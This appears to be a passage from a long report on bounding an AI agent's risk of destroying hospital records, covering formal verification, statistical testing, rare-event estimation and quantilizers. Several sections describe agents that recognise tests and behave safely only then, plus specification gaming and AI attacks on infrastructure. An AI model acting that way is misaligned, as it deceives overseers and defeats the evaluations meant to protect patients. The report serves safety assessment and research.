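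The AI can still take advantage of a poor specification. Suppose the hospital requires a clean-up script to leave at least 20% of the disk free. A script that deletes everything meets this requirement, and an AI could supply a flawless proof that it does. The hospital also has to require that every deleted file has a readable copy somewhere else, and define "readable". Ammann expects people to focus more on such questions as AI takes over the search for proofs, because everyone will then have to trust the specifications and assumptions. Part of ARIA's money is for tools that help people find gaps in them, for instance by showing unusual cases that a specification allows.

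AI has therefore begun to reduce the work of proving programs correct. If proofs become easy to produce, most of the work left in verification will be deciding what a program should do. Easier proofs would help with programs that have a clear purpose, such as a decoder or a firewall. They would help much less with a requirement like "do not harm patients", where writing the specification was always the hard part.

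### ARIA's programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a total budget of £59 million, according to its funding page. It grew out of three beliefs that Dalrymple set out in November 2023. He thought that future AI could transform or threaten civilisation, and that testing would not be reliable enough because such systems might exploit situations outside human experience. He also believed that people would eventually be able to build comprehensive, auditable models of the physical and social conditions for human flourishing.

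In his 2024 plan, he restated this as three common doubts that ARIA would try to refute. By 2026, the work on them had developed very differently.

| Doubt | Planned demonstration | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that lets experts in fields such as power grids write models and specifications | ARIA has committed all the funding and widened the scope |
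| Training AI to meet such a specification would not be competitive | A trained controller with proven safety bounds that performs better, in simulation, than controllers without them | ARIA cancelled the £18 million grant for this work |
| Nobody would use the result | A system in real use at an organisation | ARIA is funding applications, starting with cybersecurity |

ARIA meant the £18 million for a single non-profit organisation, and offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals. It stopped the competition shortly before the deadline in 2025. Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that a specialised team seemed less valuable because most of the abilities it was supposed to develop would probably soon appear in general models. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose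 none of the applicants.

Ammann, who directs the programme under the 2026 plan, reports that ARIA moved the money to the tools. Her second reason for the change of direction is that by 2026 she considered the original plan's goal less likely to be reached in time. That goal was an international consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. Using a simplified model of competition between AI developers, Dalrymple had calculated that they might all find this worthwhile only if the safe route made superhuman AI safe to release within 15 years and meanwhile yielded more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

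Neither reason is a technical failure of verification. But ARIA cancelled the part of the programme designed to show that a trained AI system can have a proven safety bound and still compete with ordinary systems, so whether this is possible remains an open question. Dalrymple's leading idea for a new demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This would be valuable, but a firewall is ordinary software, so verifying one would provide little evidence about whether anyone can prove a frontier model safe.

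In August 2026 ARIA moved the whole research area, including this programme, into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. In a note added to the page of Dalrymple's 2023 paper, ARIA said that this was a change in how it organises its research and that it affected no active funding. ARIA also planned to open a £10 million rolling call that month, shared with another programme. Under the current cybersecurity call, teams work in eight-week cycles to build components with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team attacks each finished system. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann's plan describes its toolkit and demonstrations as goals, so the results that would show whether the approach works are still to come.

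### Can a proof cover the physical world?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark have argued that provable safety is the only way to control AI that matches human abilities. In 2024 Andrew Dickson objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules. For example, engineers used formal verification on the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing itself. Dickson also pointed out that a leading 2022 simulation of a living cell covered only 20 minutes, and the cell was a deliberately simple one. Predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating whole human bodies over years.

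Omohundro replied that known physics accurately describes everything that happens in ordinary conditions on Earth, and that engineers already build reliable bridges from approximate models whose limits they know. He also denied that proofs require simulation. For example, the motion of a weight on an ideal spring can be bounded without calculating its path. Its total energy *E*, the sum of ½*mv*² from its motion and ½*kx*² from the stretched spring, stays constant, so the stretch *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). With an energy of 0.5 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point.

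This is a good answer to the claim that prediction always requires a full simulation. It works because physicists know a quantity that stays constant and nothing else pushes the weight. Nobody knows a comparable quantity for a virus in a human body. The comparison with bridges is also weaker than it looks, because the rules of bridge design assume that the engineer wants the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could probably make it fail while following the rules. Omohundro accepts that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful AI adversaries, which is why he wants proofs that cover every action open to them.

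Dickson's second objection is that even with perfect laws of physics, we could not predict what a molecule does to a person without detailed data about that person's cells. Scientists who mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, needed 1.4 petabytes to store the result. Dalrymple and colleagues would compensate for missing data by making the model more cautious, but an extremely cautious model would classify almost every new molecule as potentially lethal.

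Omohundro's answer is to prove something that does not require such data. For example, someone could use a machine that makes DNA to order to make a dangerous virus. As Hatfield-Dodds describes it, Tegmark and Omohundro originally proposed that these machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans, which he compared to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In his exchange with Dickson, Omohundro defended a simpler design, in which the machine would refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an approving authority. A proof would show that nobody can make the machine produce an unsigned sequence, and the authority would have to decide which sequences are dangerous.

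This proposal withstands Dickson's objections but claims less than the original. The proof shows only that the machine obeys the authority, so if the authority signs a harmful sequence by mistake, the machine will make it. Dickson also asked how anyone could know that a given machine is the one described in the proof. Omohundro would build in sensors that erase the machine's secret keys if anyone tampers with it. Ammann still lists identifying the machine as an unsolved problem for verified systems in general, because a proof is of little use to people who cannot tell which system it applies to.

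Dickson doubts that weaker, probabilistic guarantees would be of much interest for the worst threats, and rightly says that even a 1% chance of a machine making a deadly virus is far too high. But a sound bound of 1% a year on the risk of losing its records would be exactly what the hospital wants.

### Defending against specified attackers

Omohundro says he mainly aims to protect software, hardware and other infrastructure from attacks by AI, not to predict what an AI will think or want. The designers define a class of attackers and prove that no attacker in that class can, for instance, extract a secret key. This avoids Hatfield-Dodds's first objection, because nobody has to verify billions of parameters. Even an untrusted AI can write the programs, as long as a small checker accepts its proofs.

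The guarantee covers only the class of attackers in the model. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly reads the same memory cells, which can flip bits in neighbouring cells that the attacker has no permission to change. A proof that a program's data is safe normally assumes that bits change only when a program writes to them, so it would not cover this attack. Omohundro proposes modelling the electrical effect as well and rewriting programs so that they never read memory in the dangerous patterns. This could work for Rowhammer, now that engineers know about it, but it cannot protect against physical effects that nobody has yet modelled.

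Another critic pointed out to Omohundro that proving a program secure is different from proving it harmless to others. Proving that a database never reveals a password requires understanding that database, but proving that an AI agent will never trigger an unknown fault in another company's database requires understanding every system the agent might reach. Verified infrastructure reduces this second problem only as fast as other organisations adopt it. The critic's example was an ordinary server running an old version of its software, and many such servers exist.

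Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend that time listing the threats and asking directly whether each is a problem. He is right that the proof does not show that the model is accurate, but a list of threats is also a model of the world, usually a less precise one. Writing the assumptions down formally helps even when the model is poor, because monitoring software can compare them with what happens. If two disks fail in the same week, the hospital has a reason to doubt the assumption that failures are independent, and the bound of 3.65 × 10⁻⁶ that depends on it.

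He also doubts that people can avoid the dangers of general AI by using it only to write verified tools. Machine learning will still be better at some tasks, so companies will use it for them. Anyone can also turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and sending the answer to a robot. Omohundro replies to this type of worry that infrastructure should refuse any request from an AI unless the request comes with a proof that it obeys the rules. The robot would then reject the action. But this requires nearly all robots, laboratories and data centres to have such protection, and an AI might build its own equipment outside the system. Omohundro acknowledged that the period before everything runs on verified infrastructure would be the most dangerous.

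Good evidence, including HACMS, shows that formal methods can make particular programs and machines much harder to attack. AI may plausibly make such proofs much easier to produce, but that needs to be confirmed by results from projects like ARIA's. Proving that a general AI is safe for humanity would require a model of the world that nobody knows how to build.

The hospital needs much less than that. Of the four ways the agent could lose records, a proof about file permissions rules out deletion and overwriting in the backup store, as long as the operating system enforces the permissions. With some more work, the hospital could extend the model to encryption keys and prove that the agent never removes the last copy of one. Gradual corruption is harder to rule out. If a separate program copies the main disk to the backup store each night, it will also copy any records the agent has damaged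 there, without breaking any permission. The model describes the computers and contains no facts about patients, so it can't be used to prove that a blood type in a record is correct. To find out how often the agent damages such entries, the hospital has to test the agent on records whose correct contents are already known.

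## Bounding the failure rate by testing

The hospital can test its agent on a copy of its computers, filled with invented patient records. After each task, a program compares every record with the correct version and checks that the backups still work. Suppose the agent completes *n* tasks without destroying anything. The managers can work out how high its failure rate would have to be for this result to be surprising, but they cannot conclude that the rate is zero.

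### The rule of three

Let *p* again be the chance that a single task destroys records, and suppose that *p* is the same for every task and that the tasks are independent. The chance of *n* clean tasks is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The managers want the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

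*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is above 3/*n*, the agent has less than a 5% chance of a clean record. So a tester who plans to report 3/*n* as the upper limit after a clean record has at most a 5% chance of reporting a limit that is too low. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/*n*.

If the agent completes three million tasks without a failure, which is three years' work for it, the test puts an upper bound of 10⁻⁶ per task on its failure rate. An agent with that rate would still have a 63% chance of losing records within a year. The managers derived a target of 10⁻⁸ per task from their budget of 1% a year, and the hospital needs 300 million tasks without a failure to support it.

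Even an agent that meets the target may fail this test. If its rate is exactly 10⁻⁸, it has a 5% chance of getting through 300 million tasks without a loss. An agent with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance. If the agent destroys records once, the 95% limit rises to 4.74/*n*, so a test that allows one failure needs 474 million tasks. The vendor may prefer to correct the fault, but the hospital then has a new agent and must restart the count.

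An AI agent is easier to test than most machines because testers can run many copies at once. If each task takes a minute, 300 million tasks would take about 570 years on one copy of the hospital's computers, but about seven months on a thousand copies. A vendor with many customers might be able to afford this, but one hospital probably could not.

The hospital can reduce the testing much further by testing only the actions that could destroy records. It may be able to show, for example by a proof about file permissions, that only the 100 encryption-key replacements a year could do so. The rule of three then requires just 30,000 test replacements with no records destroyed to support the limit of one in 10,000 on the chance that a replacement destroys records.

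### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

Testing cannot practically show that a system meets the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They imagined an observer with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give the program a chance of

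*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

of running for another *t* hours without one. This is Laplace's rule for time instead of tasks. For an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, the program must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini did not claim that such reliable software is impossible. Engineers might build it, but they would not know that they had succeeded until people had used it for a very long time.

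In the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Tests can run faster than normal use only if the system normally receives inputs slowly. A flight computer handles at least ten inputs a second, so its tests take as long as real flights. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy would fall to 1.3 years. The hospital's agent is between these extremes, with about one task every 32 seconds.

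Correcting faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. In one set of test data from a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold while total testing time grew almost 12-fold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

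Another idea is to have separate teams write two programs that check each other. If each fails once in 10,000 tasks and their failures are independent, both fail on the same task only once in 100 million. But in the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini review, such programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the required level.

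*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software with the strictest safety requirements, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini describe a more practical approach in British nuclear guidelines. Designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to obtain any further safety from separate mechanisms. A hospital that followed this rule would rely much more on its disconnected backup disk than on the agent's test results.

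### What prior evidence adds

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% in the rule of three describes the test and is not the probability that the rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, the managers need a prior, which describes how likely they thought each possible rate was before the test.

Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. An engineer may be able to defend a single statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but many priors agree with that statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference as a search through all the priors that fit such partial knowledge for the one that gives the most cautious conclusion.

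In a simple case, the managers can find this prior by hand. Suppose they are 90% confident, before any tests, that the agent's rate is at most 10⁻⁹. They want to be 95% confident that it is at most 10⁻⁸. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 10⁻⁹, because any lower rate would make a clean record more likely and so strengthen the case for the agent. It puts the other 10% just above 10⁻⁸, where an unacceptable agent has the best chance of passing unnoticed. After *n* clean tasks, the odds that the agent meets the target are

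(0.9 / 0.1) × e^((10⁻⁸ − 10⁻⁹)*n*).

For 95% confidence the odds must be 19 to 1, which takes about 83 million tasks. The answer depends heavily on the prior confidence:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327 million |
| 80% | 173 million |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 94% | 21 million |

If the managers start with 50% confidence, the method requires more tests than the rule of three. If they start with 94%, it requires far fewer, but they must already believe nearly everything they want to show. A test of 3 million tasks would raise 90% confidence only to 90.2%. Littlewood and Strigini also noticed in 1993 that when the required reliability is far beyond what anyone can test, the observer essentially has to believe the conclusion before testing.

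*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is more optimistic, and states that relatively high prior confidence could make the testing of driverless cars feasible. The mathematics is correct, but the prior confidence needs evidence to support it. A vendor might point to eight earlier agents that all met the target, which by Laplace's rule gives the next agent a 90% chance of meeting it too. But the vendor would need to know that each of those agents had a failure rate below 10⁻⁹, and short tests cannot establish that either. A proof is a better source of prior confidence. If a verifier has shown that the agent's commands cannot delete backups, the main remaining doubt is whether the computers behave as modelled.

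### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the best public example of this kind of evidence. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. This is the rule of three applied to a human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

By the end of June 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had logged about 271 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. That is almost the required distance, but there has been at least one death. *Data*, an Arizona news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Kalra and Paddock's comparison counts deaths regardless of fault. Even if this were the only death,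 the upper limit for Waymo's rate would be 4.74 divided by 271 million, or about 1.75 per 100 million miles. The fleet would need a total of about 435 million miles, with no further death, to get below the human rate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. These figures imply about 3 crashes instead of about 58. With 3 events, the 95% upper limit is 7.75 divided by the distance, or about 2.9 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with a human benchmark of about 21. If the benchmark is right, Waymo's rate is therefore at least 85% lower. A few hundred million miles are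 enough to assess a type of crash that human drivers have once in 5 million miles, but not one that they have once in 90 million.

Most of the remaining doubt is about the human benchmark. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, so Waymo adjusts the human figures for injury crashes by 32%, according to Clubic. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car with fewer sensors, so the difference in crash rates may be due more to automatic emergency braking than to the driving software.

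An independent study found a smaller but still large advantage for Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough that a driver would have to report them to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The result depends partly on the researchers' own judgment of which crashes were reportable. The average for the whole fleet also may not apply to a particular city. In Austin, according to Clubic, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers' rate.

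### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures to happen by chance. The hospital did a simple version of this when it tested only key replacements. Key replacements make up one task in 10,000, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 among them contributes 10⁻⁸ to the overall rate.

Statisticians call the general method importance sampling. The tester chooses inputs that are more likely to cause failures, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If an input *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in real use and *Q*(*x*) in the test, its weight is *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). The estimated failure rate is correct on average if the test can produce every input that causes a failure. If the test almost never produces those inputs, the estimate will usually be zero.

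Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared such methods on three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely continuation. To get the right answers for comparison, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text, then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually not have produced the token at all.

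Two of their methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. Another split each set of the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its output, into two parts and assumed that the parts were independent. By combining every first part with every second part, it turned 65,536 samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones. The search methods gave the best results, but Wu and Hilton were interested in activations because searching sometimes cannot work. For example, they describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to be practically impossible to reverse. A search would almost certainly fail to find an input that gives a particular output, but we could still estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random.

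Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer estimating an unknown risk would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often gave an estimate of zero. The method that combined activations tended to overestimate the probabilities, because the two parts were not really independent.

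Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that reaches a rare event in stages. If one sample in ten passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those passes the next, stricter one, the probability of passing eight such thresholds is 10⁻⁸, but the tester never has to observe anything rarer than one in ten. Their estimates were less biased but varied more from token to token, and some were far too low. The best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. For the hospital, an overestimate wastes money, but an underestimate may lead to the loss of the archive.

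Other researchers are working on more realistic cases. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. The method steers a copy of the model towards unsafe answers and reweights the results. Dorman and colleagues estimate the probability of rare events in whole texts instead of single tokens.

A different approach is to extrapolate from near misses. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a question that gets a safe answer in one test may still have a small probability of getting a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this probability for many questions and studies how the highest value increases with the number of questions.

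Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions gets a harmful answer with probability e⁻¹⁶, or one in 9 million, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability e⁻⁸, or one in 3,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions halves the exponent. If this pattern continues, the probability is e⁻⁴, or one in 55, for the riskiest of 10,000 questions and e⁻², or one in 7, for the riskiest of 100,000. Testers can make this forecast without having seen a harmful answer. Statistical theory predicts this type of pattern for the extremes of many distributions, and Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten riskiest questions in each test.

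They tried the method on several Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions, were too low 72% of the time. The error was still large, averaging 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the hospital forecast a rate of 10⁻⁸ and the true rate were 50 times higher, its chance of losing records within a year would be 39% instead of 1%.

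Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on at most about a thousand times as many questions as they had measured. They assumed that real questions resemble those in the test and gave no margins of error. These methods can warn a developer about failures that an ordinary test would miss, but they do not yet provide an upper limit on the failure rate with a known confidence level.

### What makes the bound invalid

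The rule of three assumes that the test tasks are independent samples of the agent's real work, and that the agent behaves the same way in testing as in real work. Several common problems can make a record of 3 million tasks without a failure much less informative.

| Problem | Possible effect on the bound of one in a million | How the hospital might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The tests omit a kind of task that makes up one in 1,000 real tasks | The true rate could be about one in 1,000 | Its logs contain tasks unlike any in the test |
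| The tests consist of 3,000 tasks, each repeated 1,000 times with trivial changes | The bound could rise to one in 1,000 | Repeats nearly always have the same result, and failures come in clusters |
| The vendor updates the model | The new version has no bound of its own | The version number changes, or the agent handles old test tasks differently |
| An attacker chooses the inputs | The agent could fail every time | Failures follow files from the same source |
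| The agent recognises 90% of the tests and takes special care in those | The bound rises to one in 100,000, from the 300,000 tests that it did not recognise | Its behaviour changes when testers remove signs of a test |

A system's operational profile is the mix of tasks it meets in real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. Waymo's record on city streets likewise gave little information about how its cars would handle roadworks on freeways. In May 2026, according to *Data*, the company paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle roadworks.

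Dependence between tests is harder to deal with because a record without failures may not reveal it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may influence one another. It shows that, for driverless cars, observing some failures can allow confidence in an acceptable failure rate to grow towards certainty. This can happen because a few isolated failures among many successes are evidence that the tests do not all share one outcome, so each success is stronger evidence that the failure rate is acceptable.

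After an update, it would be wasteful to ignore everything the hospital learned about the previous version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that carries evidence over to a new version if the assessor can justify assuming that the update was an improvement. This assumption is difficult to support for a trained model, because further training to improve one ability may change its other behaviour. Waymo added about 50 million miles to its total in three months. At that pace, it would have to leave its software unchanged for well over a year to collect 275 million miles of evidence about it.

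Random testing is not designed to measure what a determined attacker can do. The hospital could sample from known attacks instead, but attackers can change their methods after learning which ones failed. Jones and colleagues also leave such adaptive attackers out of their forecasts. The hospital therefore has to estimate this risk separately, as it did for the text that makes the agent wipe a disk.

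Test recognition may be the most serious problem for capable models, because more testing does not reduce it. If the agent recognises every test, even 300 million tasks without a failure do not show how it will behave in use. Santos-Grueiro's conditional agent, for example, passed its tests and then failed in nearly half of its deployment runs. The experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues is closer to real models, but neither result shows how often today's agents recognise a test of routine maintenance. The hospital can reduce the danger by replaying real tasks from its own logs on the copied computers, so that the agent has few signs that it is being tested.

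Wu and Hilton suggest using rare-event estimation to catch a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Testers would define a mix of inputs broad enough to give every input the model could encounter in use at least a tiny probability, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action across that mix. An estimate from activations might reveal the danger even if nobody could find an input that triggers it. Testers would need a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model could not satisfy it by accident. They would also need estimators that work on long sequences of actions by large models, whereas Wu and Hilton's handle single tokens from models with at most four layers.

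## Designing an agent whose risk is bounded as it acts

Testing measures the risk of an existing agent. Designers can also limit the risk in advance by controlling how the agent chooses each action. Researchers have proposed several such designs, and some can in principle reach the hospital's limit of one loss in 100 million tasks. All of them require the hospital to already know something, such as how safe its technicians are or which theories of its computers might be true.

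### Choosing among the better ordinary actions

An agent that always takes the action with the highest score will exploit any mistake in the scoring. Suppose the hospital scores ways of freeing disk space by how much space they free. Technicians use many methods, and in one job out of 1,000 one recklessly deletes the backups, which frees the most space. An agent that maximises the score would delete the backups every time.

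MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an alternative called a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while she was a researcher there. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted policy, such as the technicians' usual practice. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. With *q* = 0.1, the agent picks from the highest-scoring tenth of what the technicians do. It would delete the backups in one job out of 100, which is ten times as often as the technicians do but far from every time.

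Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the property behind Taylor's guarantee. If the base distribution gives action *a* the probability *D*(*a*), the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Let *c*(*a*) be the expected harm from the action, which is never negative. Then

expected harm ≤ Σ (*D*(*a*)/*q*) × *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × the base distribution's expected harm.

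If technicians destroy records in one task in a billion, an agent with *q* = 0.1 does so in at most one in 100 million, which is the hospital's target. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

The base rate is hard to verify. By the rule of three, the hospital would need 3 billion tasks without a loss, or 3,000 years of work, to show that its technicians meet it. If their true rate is one in a million, the agent's limit is only one in 100,000.

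The guarantee also requires that good effects don't cancel out bad ones in the base rate. Suppose technicians use ten methods equally often. Nine of them each rescue one damaged record, while the fastest destroys nine records, so the average net loss is zero. If the score rewards speed, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 always uses the fastest method and loses nine records per task, even though the bound of ten times the average loss is zero. Carey shows that quantilizers have no guarantee when such hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large. The hospital can avoid this problem by counting only losses.

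Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated hopping robot was scored for leaning forward instead of moving forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise its score, achieved high scores but poor real performance on all three tasks, and quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation of the human demonstrations on the hopping task, but imitation worked somewhat better than quantilizing on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

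MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they act repeatedly. Suppose the archive is lost only if someone disables an alarm, pauses the backups and then wipes a disk. If technicians take each step independently with probability one in 1,000, they do all three once in a billion tasks. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with *q* = 0.1 may take each one with probability one in 100, and all three once in a million tasks. If it instead ranks complete plans and picks from the best tenth, it does all three at most once in 100 million tasks. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes a kind of independence between the costs. Harm that depends on a combination of steps may violate that assumption.

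### Where the trusted distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer to someone who picks an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. To use a quantilizer, the hospital would need a trusted heap of commands to pick from. It cannot write down the probability of every command a technician might type, so in practice it would train a model to imitate the technicians.

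An imitation of the technicians can be dangerous even if the technicians are not. Suppose they have done a million tasks without wiping the archive, and would never do so. Under Laplace's rule, a model that learned only from this record would still assign a probability of about one in a million to wiping the archive on the next task. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could then wipe it as often as once in 100,000 tasks, which is 1,000 times the hospital's limit.

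*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses a related method, which penalises an agent for departing from a base policy. If the base policy is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted policy, an agent that stays close to the imitation may not stay close to the trusted policy. This is because the imitation learns to assign high probability to the trusted policy's actions, but also leaves some probability for actions that policy would never take. More training data reduces this problem only very slowly.

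Developers also have to consider how much ability they give up. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that making agents optimise less strongly would not be worthwhile, because it restricts their planning everywhere, including where there is no danger. The hospital could accept this restriction for disk maintenance, where an ordinary good solution is enough. The restriction matters more in research, where people want an AI to find solutions that no human would have tried.

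### Setting the level of caution from past cases

The hospital could check each command instead of trusting a whole distribution of actions. A monitor gives each command a risk score, and the agent hands the task to a technician if the score is above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff makes the system more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use past cases to choose such a cutoff so that the average loss on the next case stays below a limit.

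The method relies on exchangeability, which, as *MultiRisk* (2025) informally explains it, means that the data points are equally likely to come in any order. Independent tasks from one unchanging source meet this condition, but tasks that become harder every month do not, because the newest task is likely to be the hardest.

Suppose the hospital has *n* past cases and wants a failure probability of at most α on the next one. A failure means that the agent acts alone and does damage. The derivation has three steps:

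1. Put the new task together with the *n* past ones. If someone knew the results of all *n* + 1, they could choose the least cautious cutoff with at most α(*n* + 1) failures. By exchangeability, the new task is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so it fails with probability at most α.
2. The hospital does not know the result of the new task, so it assumes a failure. It chooses the least cautious cutoff for which the number of past failures *F* satisfies (*F* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.
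3. This cutoff is at least as cautious as the one in the first step. If more caution never causes a failure, the limit α still holds.

With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, the condition is *F* + 1 ≤ 10, so at most 9 of the cases may fail. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes the condition as a loss budget of (*n* + 1)α. Here the budget is 10 failures, and the unknown case counts as one.

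For a limit of 10⁻⁸, the hospital needs 99,999,999 past cases with no failures. If it has fewer, no cutoff meets the condition, and the method falls back on the most cautious setting, in which the technicians do everything. The method needs about a third of the 300 million tests that the rule of three requires, but its claim is weaker because it limits the average risk over many possible sets of past cases and does not give 95% confidence in the set that the hospital collected.

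Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut. They used 1,000 images to choose a setting and allowed the model to miss 10% of each growth on average. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, it missed an average of 9.87%. Results for individual divisions had a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many exceeded the 10% limit.

The guarantee weakens when tasks change. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) measures this change by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If losses lie between 0 and 1, moving from one distribution to the other changes the expected loss by at most this distance. Suppose the past cases are independent, and next year one task in 10,000 is of a kind that never occurred before. The distance is one in 10,000, so a limit of 1% on the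 expected loss rises only to 1.01%, but a limit of one in 100 million rises to about one in 10,000.

If the hospital knows how its mix of tasks will change, it can correct for this by giving some past cases more weight, but it cannot correct for a kind of task missing from its records. *CARE* (2026) applies conformal risk control to invented statements in AI summaries of medical documents, and likewise assumes that the documents used to set the controls come from the same source as those summarized in use.

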